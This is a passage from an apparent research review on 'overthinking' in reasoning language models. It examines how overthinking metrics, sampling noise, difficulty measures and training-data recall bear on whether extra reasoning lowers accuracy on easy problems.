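OR is the share of reasoning tokens that come after accuracy peaks. AD is the accuracy lost between that peak and the end of the trace. If a model's accuracy peaks at 90% after 1,000 tokens and is 80% when the trace ends at 4,000 tokens, OR is 75% and AD is 10 points.

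Guan and colleagues ran this on six open models and 963 questions, with 16 traces per question from each model. The questions came from three years of AIME, MATH500, GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA) and LiveCodeBench. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the best point, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 points lower than at that point. Reasoning as a whole still doubled accuracy, from 36% with no reasoning to 72% at the end of the trace.

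OR includes failed effort as well as redundant checking. If none of the sampled answers is ever correct, every point scores zero, so the earliest "best" point is the start and the formula counts the whole trace as overthinking.

AD can never be negative, because the end of the trace is one of the points from which the best is chosen. Noise also inflates it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 20 points, so further reasoning makes no difference. With 16 answers sampled per point, some points will score higher by chance, and the best will average about 73%. AD would then average about 23 points, although the true loss is zero. This error doesn't occur when a model is always right or always wrong, and it is greatest on questions where the model is unsure.

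The paper's robustness checks confirm that noise raises the figures. Guan and colleagues recalculated both measures using only some of the 16 answers at each point:

| Answers per point | OR | AD |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.7% | 11.07 points |
| 8 | 69.1% | 9.87 points |
| 12 | 66.2% | 9.34 points |
| 16 | 64.3% | 9.03 points |

AD was still falling at 16 answers, which the paper does not treat as enough to find the true best point. Sampling noise shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers, and the four AD values lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against that quantity. Extending the line to an unlimited number of answers gives a loss of about 7 points. The published 95% interval for AD, 8.4 to 9.7 points, does not account for the limited number of answers, because it treats the sampled answers as fixed.

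More sampling would not remove the advantage of hindsight. If a model's true chance of being right rises and falls along a trace, its peak will usually be higher than its final value, even when further reasoning does no harm on average. Similarly, a share's highest price of the year is usually above its price on the last day of trading.

### Most waste, least harm

The results by benchmark separate the two kinds of overthinking clearly. These are averages over the six models:

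| Benchmark | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with full reasoning | OR | AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.83 points |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.88 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.42 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 16.98 points |

MATH-500 had the most redundant reasoning and the smallest loss, so a method that cuts redundant tokens there could save a lot of money and hardly change the number of correct answers. GPQA-Diamond had less redundancy but a loss nine times as large. Across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, OR and AD had a weak negative correlation of −0.33.

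Part of this difference comes from a ceiling effect. The models' final answers were correct on about 95% of MATH-500, so they could have lost at most about 5 points there. Noise probably contributes too, since it inflates AD most where a model's answers are uncertain.

The models finished with similar accuracy on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, so the ceiling does not explain the gap in measured loss between them. The loss was 4.88 points on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 16.98 on GPQA-Diamond, where it is one of four options. Lucky hits would produce such a gap, which goes against the free-form result that Caldarella and colleagues used in their reply. But answer format cannot be the whole explanation, because the loss was 12.42 points on LiveCodeBench, which requires complete programs.

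### Continuing from a correct answer

Harm can also be measured without picking the best stopping point in hindsight. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) compare two probabilities at the same point in a trace, the chance π that the answer the model would give now is correct and the chance Φ that its final answer will be correct if it continues. Stopping improves accuracy on average only where π is larger than Φ. If both are 50%, continuing will turn some right answers into wrong ones but correct an equal number of wrong ones.

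To estimate the difference, they forced a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to give an answer every 512 tokens as it worked through MATH-500. In each trace, they took the first point within the first 2,048 tokens where the forced answer was correct. They did this regardless of how the trace had originally ended, to avoid selecting for bad endings. This gave 379 points, and they sampled four new continuations from each.

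Continuing from a correct answer lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2), a small but real harm. Some of the 379 correct answers may have been lucky, which would inflate the measured drop. An oracle that stopped each trace at its best checkpoint gained only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a larger model with 7 billion parameters. Guan and colleagues found a similar loss of 1.83 points on the same benchmark.

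These figures are far below the 33 points that Caldarella and colleagues found on AIME. AIME is much harder than MATH-500, but difficulty alone may not explain the gap. On OlympiadBench, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model's final accuracy was only 48.8%, Zhou and colleagues found that 3.8% of traces had a correct answer early and a wrong one at the end. The count also depends on how often answers are forced. In 240 traces, Zhou and colleagues found five harmful cases when they forced an answer every 512 tokens and seven when they did so every 256. Caldarella and colleagues forced answers far more often, at every line break. Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

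Another of their experiments raises doubts about how much can be inferred from a wrong forced answer partway through a trace, because the model may recover if it continues reasoning. At 90 of the points where the model had a correct answer, they inserted a sentence claiming that it had made an error and giving a wrong answer instead. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, it was correct only 32.2% of the time. When they let the model continue, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false claim.

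Accuracy curves can also make long reasoning look harmful when it is helping, because the model finishes easy problems early and correctly, so the traces that remain are mostly on hard ones. Among traces still running after about 2,000 tokens, accuracy falls as the token count rises. But when Zhou and colleagues followed the same traces over time, accuracy rose between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, by 8.5 points for the smaller model and 20.0 for the larger. The same selection could affect a result in *Thinking Past the Answer*, where the chance of still being correct dropped to about 20% some 100 steps after the first correct answer, since only long traces last that many steps.

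Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models on eight benchmarks, including some outside mathematics. When a stopping method produced a correct answer partway through a trace, they measured how often answers taken later in the same trace were wrong. This rate was higher on GPQA-Diamond than on MATH-500 for all five models. It was 13.3% compared with 3.6% for gpt-oss-20b, and 17.3% compared with 1.6% for R1-Qwen3-8B. The difference between the two benchmarks therefore does not depend on choosing the best point in each trace, although the earlier correct answer may have been lucky.

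Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether noise alone could explain the reversals. They chose random points along each trace and sampled eight answers at each. They then fitted a model in which accuracy never falls as reasoning gets longer, and used it to simulate the drops that random sampling would produce. The real drops were larger than the simulated ones by 1.17 percentage points on average, and by 3.55 points for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. These numbers cannot be compared directly with AD, because they average the drops over all pairs of earlier and later points, while AD measures the drop from the best point to the end. The analysis also left out GPQA-Diamond, the benchmark with the largest measured loss in Guan and colleagues' results.

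The remaining harm is unevenly spread. Zhou and colleagues found that the model kept its correct answer in all four continuations at 348 of their 379 points. It kept the answer only 47.9% of the time at the 12 points whose original traces had ended in a wrong answer, compared with 98.0% at the others. The researchers also sampled eight new traces for each of 367 problems, and ten of those problems produced 40% of the harmful traces.

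## What counts as an easy problem, and whether the harm falls there

A few problems may account for much of the harm from extra reasoning, and the claim under study is that these are the easy ones. But researchers measure easiness in at least five ways, and a problem can be easy by one measure and hard by another.

### Five measures

Many studies use human judgment or performance to decide which problems are easy. MATH-500 problems carry levels from 1 to 5, and programming contests record how many teams solved each problem. These labels have the advantage of not depending on the model's answers, but they describe what is easy for people, which can be hard for a model. Malik (2024), in *Lost in the Logic*, tested GPT-4 on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, using difficulty ratings from a test-preparation site. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got only 35.1% of the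 easiest puzzles right, while guessing among the five options would give 20%.

Puzzle size is another measure of difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), gave models four kinds of puzzle and made each harder by adding pieces. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. An experimenter can therefore raise the difficulty in small steps without changing the rules.

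The number of moves in a solution is a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Lawsen (2025) points out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that a long solution may involve only routine work, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule.

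Even within one puzzle, a larger version can be easier than a smaller one. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across the river in a four-person boat but struggled with five pairs in a three-person boat. Gemini also had little trouble with two-person boats, the kind in the 11-move puzzle that Claude failed, so the same puzzle may be easy for one model and hard for another.

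A model's own success rate without reasoning accounts for such differences and shows directly whether the model needs reasoning. But defining easy problems this way builds in part of the claim that the harm falls on them, because reasoning cannot raise the score on a problem the model always solves directly or lower it on one the model never does.

Another measure of difficulty is the smallest token budget at which the model answers reliably. Suppose a model solves a word problem 20% of the time when it answers directly and 95% of the time after 300 tokens of arithmetic. The problem is hard by direct success but easy by this measure, because a little reasoning is enough. This minimum budget would be the most useful quantity for an adaptive system to have. Estimates of it come from forcing the model to stop reasoning and answer, so lucky guesses can make a problem look easier than it is.

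Trace length is the easiest measure of difficulty to collect and the least reliable. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 used 936 tokens to add 2 and 3, so a long trace may come from a trivial problem. A short trace may come from a problem far beyond the model, since Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote more as puzzles grew, then less as they approached the size at which they stopped solving them. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) cites experiments in which models wrote too much on simple problems and too little on hard ones. Some researchers also define overthinking by length, as *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) initially does, so using length to measure difficulty as well would make the test circular.

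None of these measures shows whether a problem is familiar, meaning the model saw it or something very close to it in training. Even a hard olympiad problem can be familiar if it is famous, and an easy sum can be new if its numbers are freshly chosen. Human contestants did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested did worse. One explanation they offer, but did not test, is that the models had seen more of the 2024 problems. They also suspect, again without testing it, that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which could explain why models fail them so early.

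Direct success is the measure most likely to count familiar problems as easy, because a model can answer immediately either when a problem needs few steps or when it remembers the answer. Whether the harm from extra reasoning falls on easy problems is a separate question from whether familiarity causes it.

### Sorting problems by a single attempt

Measuring easiness by whether a model succeeds without reasoning also invites a statistical error, which can make reasoning appear to hurt on easy problems and help on hard ones even when it has no effect. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 problems, with or without reasoning. An experimenter lets the model answer each problem once directly, calls the 70 it solves "easy" and the other 30 "hard", and then runs it again with reasoning.

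| Group | Problems | Direct attempt used for sorting | With reasoning | Second direct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy" | 70 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| "Hard" | 30 | 0% | 70% | 70% |

The easy and hard groups differ only in luck. The model happened to solve the 70 problems in the easy group and fail those in the hard group, and on any new attempt it solves 70% of each. Regression to the mean therefore makes reasoning seem to lower accuracy by 30 points on the easy group and raise it by 70 points on the hard group.

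The remedy is to label the problems with one set of direct attempts and measure the baseline with another. In the example, the second direct attempt gives 70% in both groups, so the apparent effect of reasoning disappears.

Using more attempts to label problems as easy does not fix this by itself. If "easy" meant five correct direct answers out of five, about 17 of the 100 problems would qualify by chance, and their accuracy would still appear to drop from 100% to 70%. More attempts do help distinguish problems that really differ in difficulty, but the baseline still has to come from separate attempts.

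Real problems do differ in difficulty, so the error usually exaggerates a pattern rather than creating one. Suppose the model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, and reasoning again makes no difference. If the problems are sorted by whether the model solves them in a single attempt, accuracy would seem to fall from 100% to about 76% on the "easy" group and rise from 0% to about 57% on the "hard" group. Measuring the baseline with separate attempts would show no change in either group, but would still show that one is easier than the other.

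Human difficulty labels and puzzle sizes avoid the error because they don't depend on the model's answers. They therefore test the claim more fairly than a single direct attempt does, though they match what is easy for the model less closely.

### Small puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* is the best-known evidence for the claim. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base. They took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and used a program to check every move.

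The paper reports that models without thinking did as well as or better than thinking models on small puzzles, that thinking models did better on medium ones, and that both failed completely on large ones. The abstract states that standard models "surprisingly outperform" reasoning models on the small puzzles, but the results section says only that their performance was "comparable to, or even better than" that of the thinking models. The weaker wording doesn't show how often thinking hurt performance.

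One of the two comparisons behind the regimes gives both versions the same total number of tokens and reports pass@k, which favors short answers. Suppose direct answering is right 60% of the time and uses 500 tokens, while reasoning is right 95% of the time and uses 5,000. The model can then make ten direct attempts with the tokens needed for one reasoned attempt, and at least one of the ten will almost certainly be right. Direct answering scores higher even though each reasoned attempt is much more likely to be right. This is a fair way to compare token efficiency when a program can check the answers, but it cannot show that reasoning makes answers worse.

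The other comparison is the better test of harm because it plots ordinary accuracy for each puzzle and size, but its baseline may also have included some reasoning. The prompts included an instruction to list complete sets of moves when exploring solutions in the "thinking process", and a model with thinking off could do that in its visible answer.

Shojaee and colleagues also examined the solutions Claude proposed in its reasoning traces. On the Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, these solutions became less accurate as the trace went on, which the researchers took as a sign of overthinking. With five to seven disks, the solutions became slightly more accurate, and with eight or more, almost none were correct.

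Much of that decline could come from the counting rule, which recorded each distinct solution only once, at its first appearance. The Tower of Hanoi has a single shortest solution, so if Claude found it early and repeated it five times, only the first would count. Any new solution later in the trace would have to be longer than necessary or wrong. The traces therefore show that Claude kept trying alternatives after solving easy puzzles, which is wasted reasoning, but they don't show that it ended on a wrong answer.

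The published criticisms concern the hardest puzzles. Lawsen argued that models failed large Tower of Hanoi puzzles because the full list of moves was too long to write out, and that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a three-person boat, six or more pairs cannot get across. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though the test was small.

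Shojaee and colleagues replied that the failures began at seven or eight disks, well within the output limit, and that the first wrong move came early in the list of moves. They dropped the unsolvable puzzles and pointed out that models already failed River Crossing with three pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, which removes most of the length problem, but it still began to fail at around eight disks.

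The result on small puzzles still stands after this dispute, mostly because neither critic tested it. Lawsen did not discuss small puzzles, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested no model without reasoning, so they could not have found that such a model did better.

### Right every time

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested for harm by putting the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond to each model 25 times with a prompt to answer directly and 25 times with a prompt to think step by step. They measured average accuracy and counted the questions that a model answered correctly on all 25 attempts with each prompt.

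The step-by-step prompt raised the average accuracy of all five ordinary chat models. The largest gains were 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the smallest was a statistically insignificant 4.4 for GPT-4o-mini. But the share of questions answered correctly every time fell significantly for three of the five models, with the largest fall, 17.2 points or about 34 questions, for Gemini 1.5 Pro. That share rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hardly changed for GPT-4o.

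Meincke and colleagues conclude that chain of thought can cause errors on "easy" questions that the model would otherwise get right. Their comparison avoids the selection error because they counted perfect scores the same way under both prompts, so random luck would affect both counts equally.

However, a perfect score over 25 attempts is a strict standard that a tiny loss of accuracy can break. A model that is right 99% of the time has only a 78% chance of giving 25 correct answers in a row, and at 97% the chance falls to 47%. Gemini 1.5 Pro could therefore have lost its perfect score on dozens of questions while losing only a point or two of accuracy on each. That would matter to someone who needs the right answer every time, but it would matter little to someone who asks once, and the average gain on the other questions was larger.

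The questions it lost may not all have been easy, either. A model that answers directly and strongly favors one option will give the same answer 25 times, even if that answer is a guess. Some of these consistent guesses will be right. Chain of thought takes a different path each time, so it can disrupt lucky guesses as well as answers based on solid knowledge.

Telling a reasoning model to think step by step had less effect on average. Accuracy rose by about 3 points for o3-mini and o4-mini and fell by 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose share of perfect scores fell by 13.1 points. These models reason under either prompt, so the test doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning.

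### Where accuracy peaks

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of reasoning directly and used human labels for difficulty. They ran two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, at 32 token budgets from 500 to 16,000. If a model was about to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When it reached the budget, they stopped its reasoning and forced an answer.

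On MATH-500, accuracy on problems at levels 1 and 2 peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while accuracy at level 5 kept rising until about 8,000. Answers began to change from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right at 2,000 tokens on the easy problems and at 8,000 on the hardest.

The claim predicts this result, but the position of a peak doesn't show how much accuracy falls after it. Accuracy on easy problems quickly reaches nearly 100%, and after that even a small dip will make the peak look early.

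The method also extends reasoning most on easy problems. A model that would have stopped at 1,000 tokens has to continue for up to 15,000 more, while one that needs 8,000 tokens for a hard problem has to add far fewer. To check whether the forcing mattered, Zhou, Ling and colleagues looked at 312 runs in which DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote more than 8,000 tokens unprompted, and found accuracy similar to that of forced runs of similar length. But they report that 78% of the unprompted runs were on problems at difficulty levels 4 and 5, so the check provides little evidence about easy ones.

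Some of the paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile. For the 60 AIME problems, it lists 24 changes from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong between budgets of 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. That would be a net loss of 55 correct answers, yet accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, or about half a problem. In 560 unforced runs, nearly all on MATH-500, the model was right only about 55% of the time, while the six open models that Guan and colleagues tested averaged 95% on that benchmark. The difference between easy and hard problems may be real, but the evidence here is weak until someone repeats the experiment.

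### Harm on harder questions

The claim has less support from tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three benchmarks in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. One benchmark, HiToM, uses stories in which people move an object and leave the room. An order-0 question asks where the object really is. An order-1 question asks where one person thinks it is, an order-2 question where one person thinks another thinks it is, and so on up to order 4.

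The table shows how many points higher or lower each reasoning version scored than its counterpart.

| Reasoning version and counterpart | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4o | +1.7 | +22.0 | +16.2 | +21.7 | +8.4 |
| o4-mini and GPT-4o | +2.1 | +3.9 | −11.1 | −11.5 | −13.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | +0.9 | +11.2 | −9.2 | −34.1 | −41.2 |
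| Qwen3-8B, thinking on and off | +0.4 | +1.2 | −10.8 | −13.3 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on and off | +2.9 | +14.6 | +5.4 | +20.0 | +4.2 |

All five reasoning versions did at least slightly better on questions of the two easiest orders. Three of them did worse on every harder order, while o3 and Qwen3-32B did better on those too.

Changing the effort setting gave a similar result. On HiToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort to 69.3% at the highest. On the two simpler benchmarks, ToMATO and ToMBench, effort made almost no difference. Still, every reasoning version scored below its non-reasoning counterpart on ToMATO, even though that benchmark goes no further than order 2. Even within ToMATO, Qwen3-8B lost more at order 2 (about 9 points, averaged over five kinds of mental state) than at order 1 (about 2 points).

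A cap on output length may explain part of the harm. Gong and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens on models that allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a cap would end its output, and a trace cut off before it finishes has no answer to score. If the cap also applied to o3's hidden reasoning, it would have affected the high-effort runs most.

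Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and forced an answer, its score on HiToM rose to 70.6%, compared with 48.1% for ordinary thinking and 55.8% for none. So a moderate amount of reasoning helped a lot on these hard questions, as long as the model then answered. The result does not support the claim about easy questions, because reasoning did no harm at orders 0 and 1 even with the cap.

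Gong and colleagues also argue that thinking and not thinking have complementary strengths. At order 4, Qwen3-32B solved 58 questions in both modes, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without. Their scores imply 240 questions at this order, so if success in one mode were independent of success in the other, about 43 questions would be solved in both. The real overlap is not much larger, so many of the successes in only one mode could be luck. Testing this would require measuring how often two slightly different runs in the same mode disagree, which is also the remedy for the selection error.

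Malik's LSAT study is also evidence against the claim, though it dates from 2024 and uses older models. It covers 413 logic puzzles. Malik asked each question five times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, and compared direct answering with a "let's think step by step" prompt. With the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose 4 points on the easiest puzzles, from 35.1% to 39.1%. Its overall accuracy rose from 30.0% to 33.0%, which implies a gain of about 2.8 points on the rest. GPT-3.5 gained 4.9 points on the easiest puzzles and about 1.3 on the others.

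These differences are small, and the easiest level had only 65 puzzles. Those puzzles are also a limited test of harm, because GPT-4 got most of them wrong without reasoning, so there were few correct answers that reasoning could have turned into wrong ones.

In another experiment, Malik gave GPT-3.5 between one and five worked examples before puzzles of a single type. The best prompts raised accuracy on the easiest puzzles from 23.6% to as much as 36.3%, but some lowered accuracy on the hardest. Malik suggests that an example helps the model avoid careless mistakes on easy puzzles but can make it stick to an unsuitable method on hard ones. The baseline already included a step-by-step prompt, so the experiment shows the effect of the examples, not of chain of thought itself.

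The programming studies after 2023 did not find a consistent loss on easy problems. The measured harm from long traces was far greater on GPQA-Diamond than on MATH-500.

### The type of task

The type of task may be a better way to sort problems than difficulty. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected results from 110 papers, which gave 1,218 comparisons of chain of thought with direct answering. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose from 56.1 to 56.8, a gain too small to justify the extra computation.

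They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Chain of thought made little difference on school science questions, whether from ARC-Easy or the harder ARC-Challenge. It made a large difference on both easy and hard mathematics. The largest gain for any model was 66.9 points on GSM8K, which consists of grade school problems, and 41.6 points on the much harder MATH, so the benefit was not limited to hard problems.

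On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's response. The sign is a crude marker for calculation, but it separated the questions that benefited from those that did not.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution in mathematics and logic problems. Models wrote a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and then either answered directly from it, worked through it step by step, or passed it to a program that could run it. Answering directly captured only a small part of the benefit of chain of thought in many cases. Working through the plan did much better, and having a program run it usually did best. The benefit therefore came largely from carrying out steps and keeping track of the results.

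A problem can be easy for a child and still need written reasoning. A grade school word problem may take four simple calculations, each depending on the last, while a difficult chemistry question may take only one fact that the model either knows or doesn't. The number of dependent steps matches the minimum reasoning needed more closely than it matches a human difficulty label.

It also means that comparing easy with hard problems can mislead if the two groups contain different types of task. If a test's easy questions ask for facts and its hard ones ask for calculations, chain of thought would help only on the hard questions, and an experimenter might attribute the benefit to difficulty rather than task type. Puzzles and benchmarks limited to one subject reduce this risk. The study covers only prompted chat models from before reasoning models became common, and it does not control for what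 the models had seen in training.

The evidence of harm is clearest when "easy" means that the model already gets the question right every time, and even then the loss per attempt may be small. When studies measure difficulty by human labels, puzzle size or question depth, the results are mixed and do not support a general rule that reasoning hurts on easy problems and helps on hard ones.

| Study | Measure of easiness | Effect of more reasoning on easy problems | Effect on hard problems |
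|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | Puzzle size | None, or a loss | Gain at medium size; no success either way at large size |
| Meincke and colleagues | Correct on all 25 attempts | Share of such questions fell for three of five chat models and rose for one | Not separated; average over all questions rose by 4.4 to 13.5 points |
| Zhou, Ling and colleagues | Human level, 1 to 5 | Accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens | Accuracy peaked at about 8,000 tokens |
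| Gong and colleagues | Order of belief in HiToM | Gains of 0.4 to 22.0 points (orders 0 and 1) | From −41.2 to +21.7 points (orders 2 to 4) |
| Malik | Test-preparation site's rating | GPT-4 +4.0 points, GPT-3.5 +4.9 | All other levels: about +2.8 and +1.3 |
| Sprague and colleagues | Easier and harder dataset of the same type | Little change on ARC-Easy; large gains on GSM8K | Little change on ARC-Challenge; large gains on MATH |

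## The hypothesis that easy solutions are recalled from training

In 2023, Li and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT did worse on simple problems after brainstorming because it already had their solutions from training. This recall hypothesis combines five claims:

1. Easy problems and their solutions are common in training data.
2. A model answers such problems by retrieving those solutions.
3. Retrieval needs no written steps.
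4. Writing ideas or reasoning first disturbs the retrieval.
5. Hard problems have no stored solution, so there is nothing to disturb.

There is good evidence that training data contain solutions to many easy problems, but much less evidence that writing out reasoning interferes with recalling them. Without such interference, the hypothesis does not explain why extra reasoning would lower accuracy.

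### A stored solution or a learned procedure

A model that answers 48 + 37 immediately may have memorized that sum in training, or it may have learned how to add and compute the answer inside the network. There are about 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, so a model that reliably added new pairs without written steps would have to be computing the answers.

Many cases combine recall and computation. A model may recognize a type of problem from its wording, recall the usual method, and use it to compute an answer from new numbers.

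A model could answer an easy problem directly by recalling a stored solution or by computing the answer internally with a learned procedure. If it computes the answer, writing ideas first might still lead it astray, but this should happen as often on new easy problems as on those it saw in training. The recall hypothesis instead predicts that the harm falls on problems whose solutions the model has seen.

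### What the training data contain

Few developers publish their training data, so most claims about what a model has seen are guesses. Olmo 3 is an exception, because anyone can search its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of its fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for "semantic duplicates" of benchmark problems. A semantic duplicate may look quite different from the test problem, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem too. They selected the training texts closest in meaning to each test problem and had a language model judge which were duplicates.

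Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises for beginners, had at least one duplicate. So did 75.9% of the competition problems in CodeForces, where easier problems were more likely to have one. This supports the claim that solutions to easy problems are common in training data.

The CodeForces figure is less certain than the MBPP one. The judge checked up to 100 texts per problem in each of five datasets. If it wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated texts, 63% of problems would appear to have a duplicate after 100 checks. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. The judge also missed some real duplicates. Counting only the closest match for each problem gives 28.4% for CodeForces and about 90% for MBPP.

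Even by the lower CodeForces figure, many hard problems have close relatives in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found that at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The share was higher among larger puzzles, at 70% or more for grids of at least four by four.

Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose only from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training, so a model cannot necessarily retrieve the solution to a problem it has trained on. This is a weak test of retrieval, however, because reinforcement learning rewards a model's correct attempts at a problem but does not show it a worked solution.

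To see what a model learns from exposure, Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half the problems in a benchmark, using either exact copies or semantic duplicates, and then tested it on both halves. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark and training material | Half it trained on | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries), exact copies or duplicates | about +20 | about +20 |
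| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +17 | +9 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +2 | +7 |

The model improved equally on the half of MuSR it had trained on and on the other half, which suggests that it learned how to approach that kind of problem. If it had only stored individual solutions, the other half would not have improved. Exact copies of MBPP problems helped more on the trained half than on the other, which looks like some memorization of particular solutions. However, the training answers included written reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether the model could recall solutions without it.

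### Newer questions and famous findings

Another way to test for recall is to check whether a model does worse on problems it is less likely to have seen. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) gave GPT-4o 1,191 questions from LeetCode, which numbers questions in the order it adds them. GPT-4o solved 77% of the easy questions, 64% of the medium ones and 48% of the hard ones. Among medium and hard questions, it failed more often on those with higher numbers, which Jo and colleagues take as a sign of memorization.

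Jo and colleagues report no such trend for easy questions, where one would matter most for the recall hypothesis. Newer questions may also be harder than older ones with the same difficulty label. The study did not split the questions at GPT-4o's training cut-off, the date its training data end.

A stronger test would compare problems published before and after a model's training cut-off, because the model cannot have seen the later ones. Shojaee and colleagues came close to this when they reported lower scores on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. But lower accuracy on new problems would show only that familiarity helps. For the recall hypothesis to hold, reasoning must also do more harm on easy problems from before the cut-off than on equally easy ones from after it.

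Jo and colleagues then took the 750 questions that GPT-4o had solved and replaced up to three keywords in each with synonyms. GPT-4o solved 93% of them with one word changed and 91% with three. Some of the failures may be ordinary variation between attempts, since GPT-4o had already solved every question once and the researchers didn't report how often it solved the original wording on a second attempt. With one word changed, it failed about 5% of the easy questions and 15% of the hard ones. If GPT-4o had recited solutions to easy questions after recognizing their exact wording, and worked out the hard ones, it should have failed a larger share of the easy ones.

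*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on published findings relevant to policy, and familiarity with a finding did not seem to help. How often a finding had been cited by other papers had no significant effect on accuracy (odds ratio 1.08, where 1 means no effect; p = 0.84). The models were right only 39% of the time on a case from a famous experiment, in which more parents picked up their children late after day-care centers began fining them for it. Citations only roughly indicate how often a finding appears in training data, and this result does not rule out a modest effect. But it suggests that models can fail to use a finding that appeared many times in their training data when it goes against intuition.

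### Familiar problems with a changed condition

Recitation is easier to detect when someone changes a familiar problem so that the usual solution gives the wrong answer. To build *RoR-Bench*, a Chinese-language test, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025, *Recitation over Reasoning*) collected 158 simple text problems, mostly classic puzzles from books and homework, and changed each one slightly. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other, and the model must work out when they meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

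DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5% on the originals and 22.7% on the altered versions. The average drop across all the models was 52 points. Some of this drop could have come from models "correcting" what they took for typing errors, so Yan and colleagues also told them that the problems contained no mistakes and to follow the literal wording. The average drop was still 47 points. Part of it may have come from the 32 altered problems that have no solution, since models may expect every problem to have one.

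Yan and colleagues told the people writing the altered versions not to change only the numbers, because models handle new numbers well. This suggests that the models recalled a learned method for each type of problem, rather than a finished answer, and applied it where it no longer fit.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) similarly tested models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. In one well-known riddle, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and stays dry because the river is frozen. In one variant, the day is hot and rainy, and the dog's fur stays dry because the dog is bald. The best models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles, but OpenAI's o3 solved only 59.7% of the variants and GPT-4o 29.5%.

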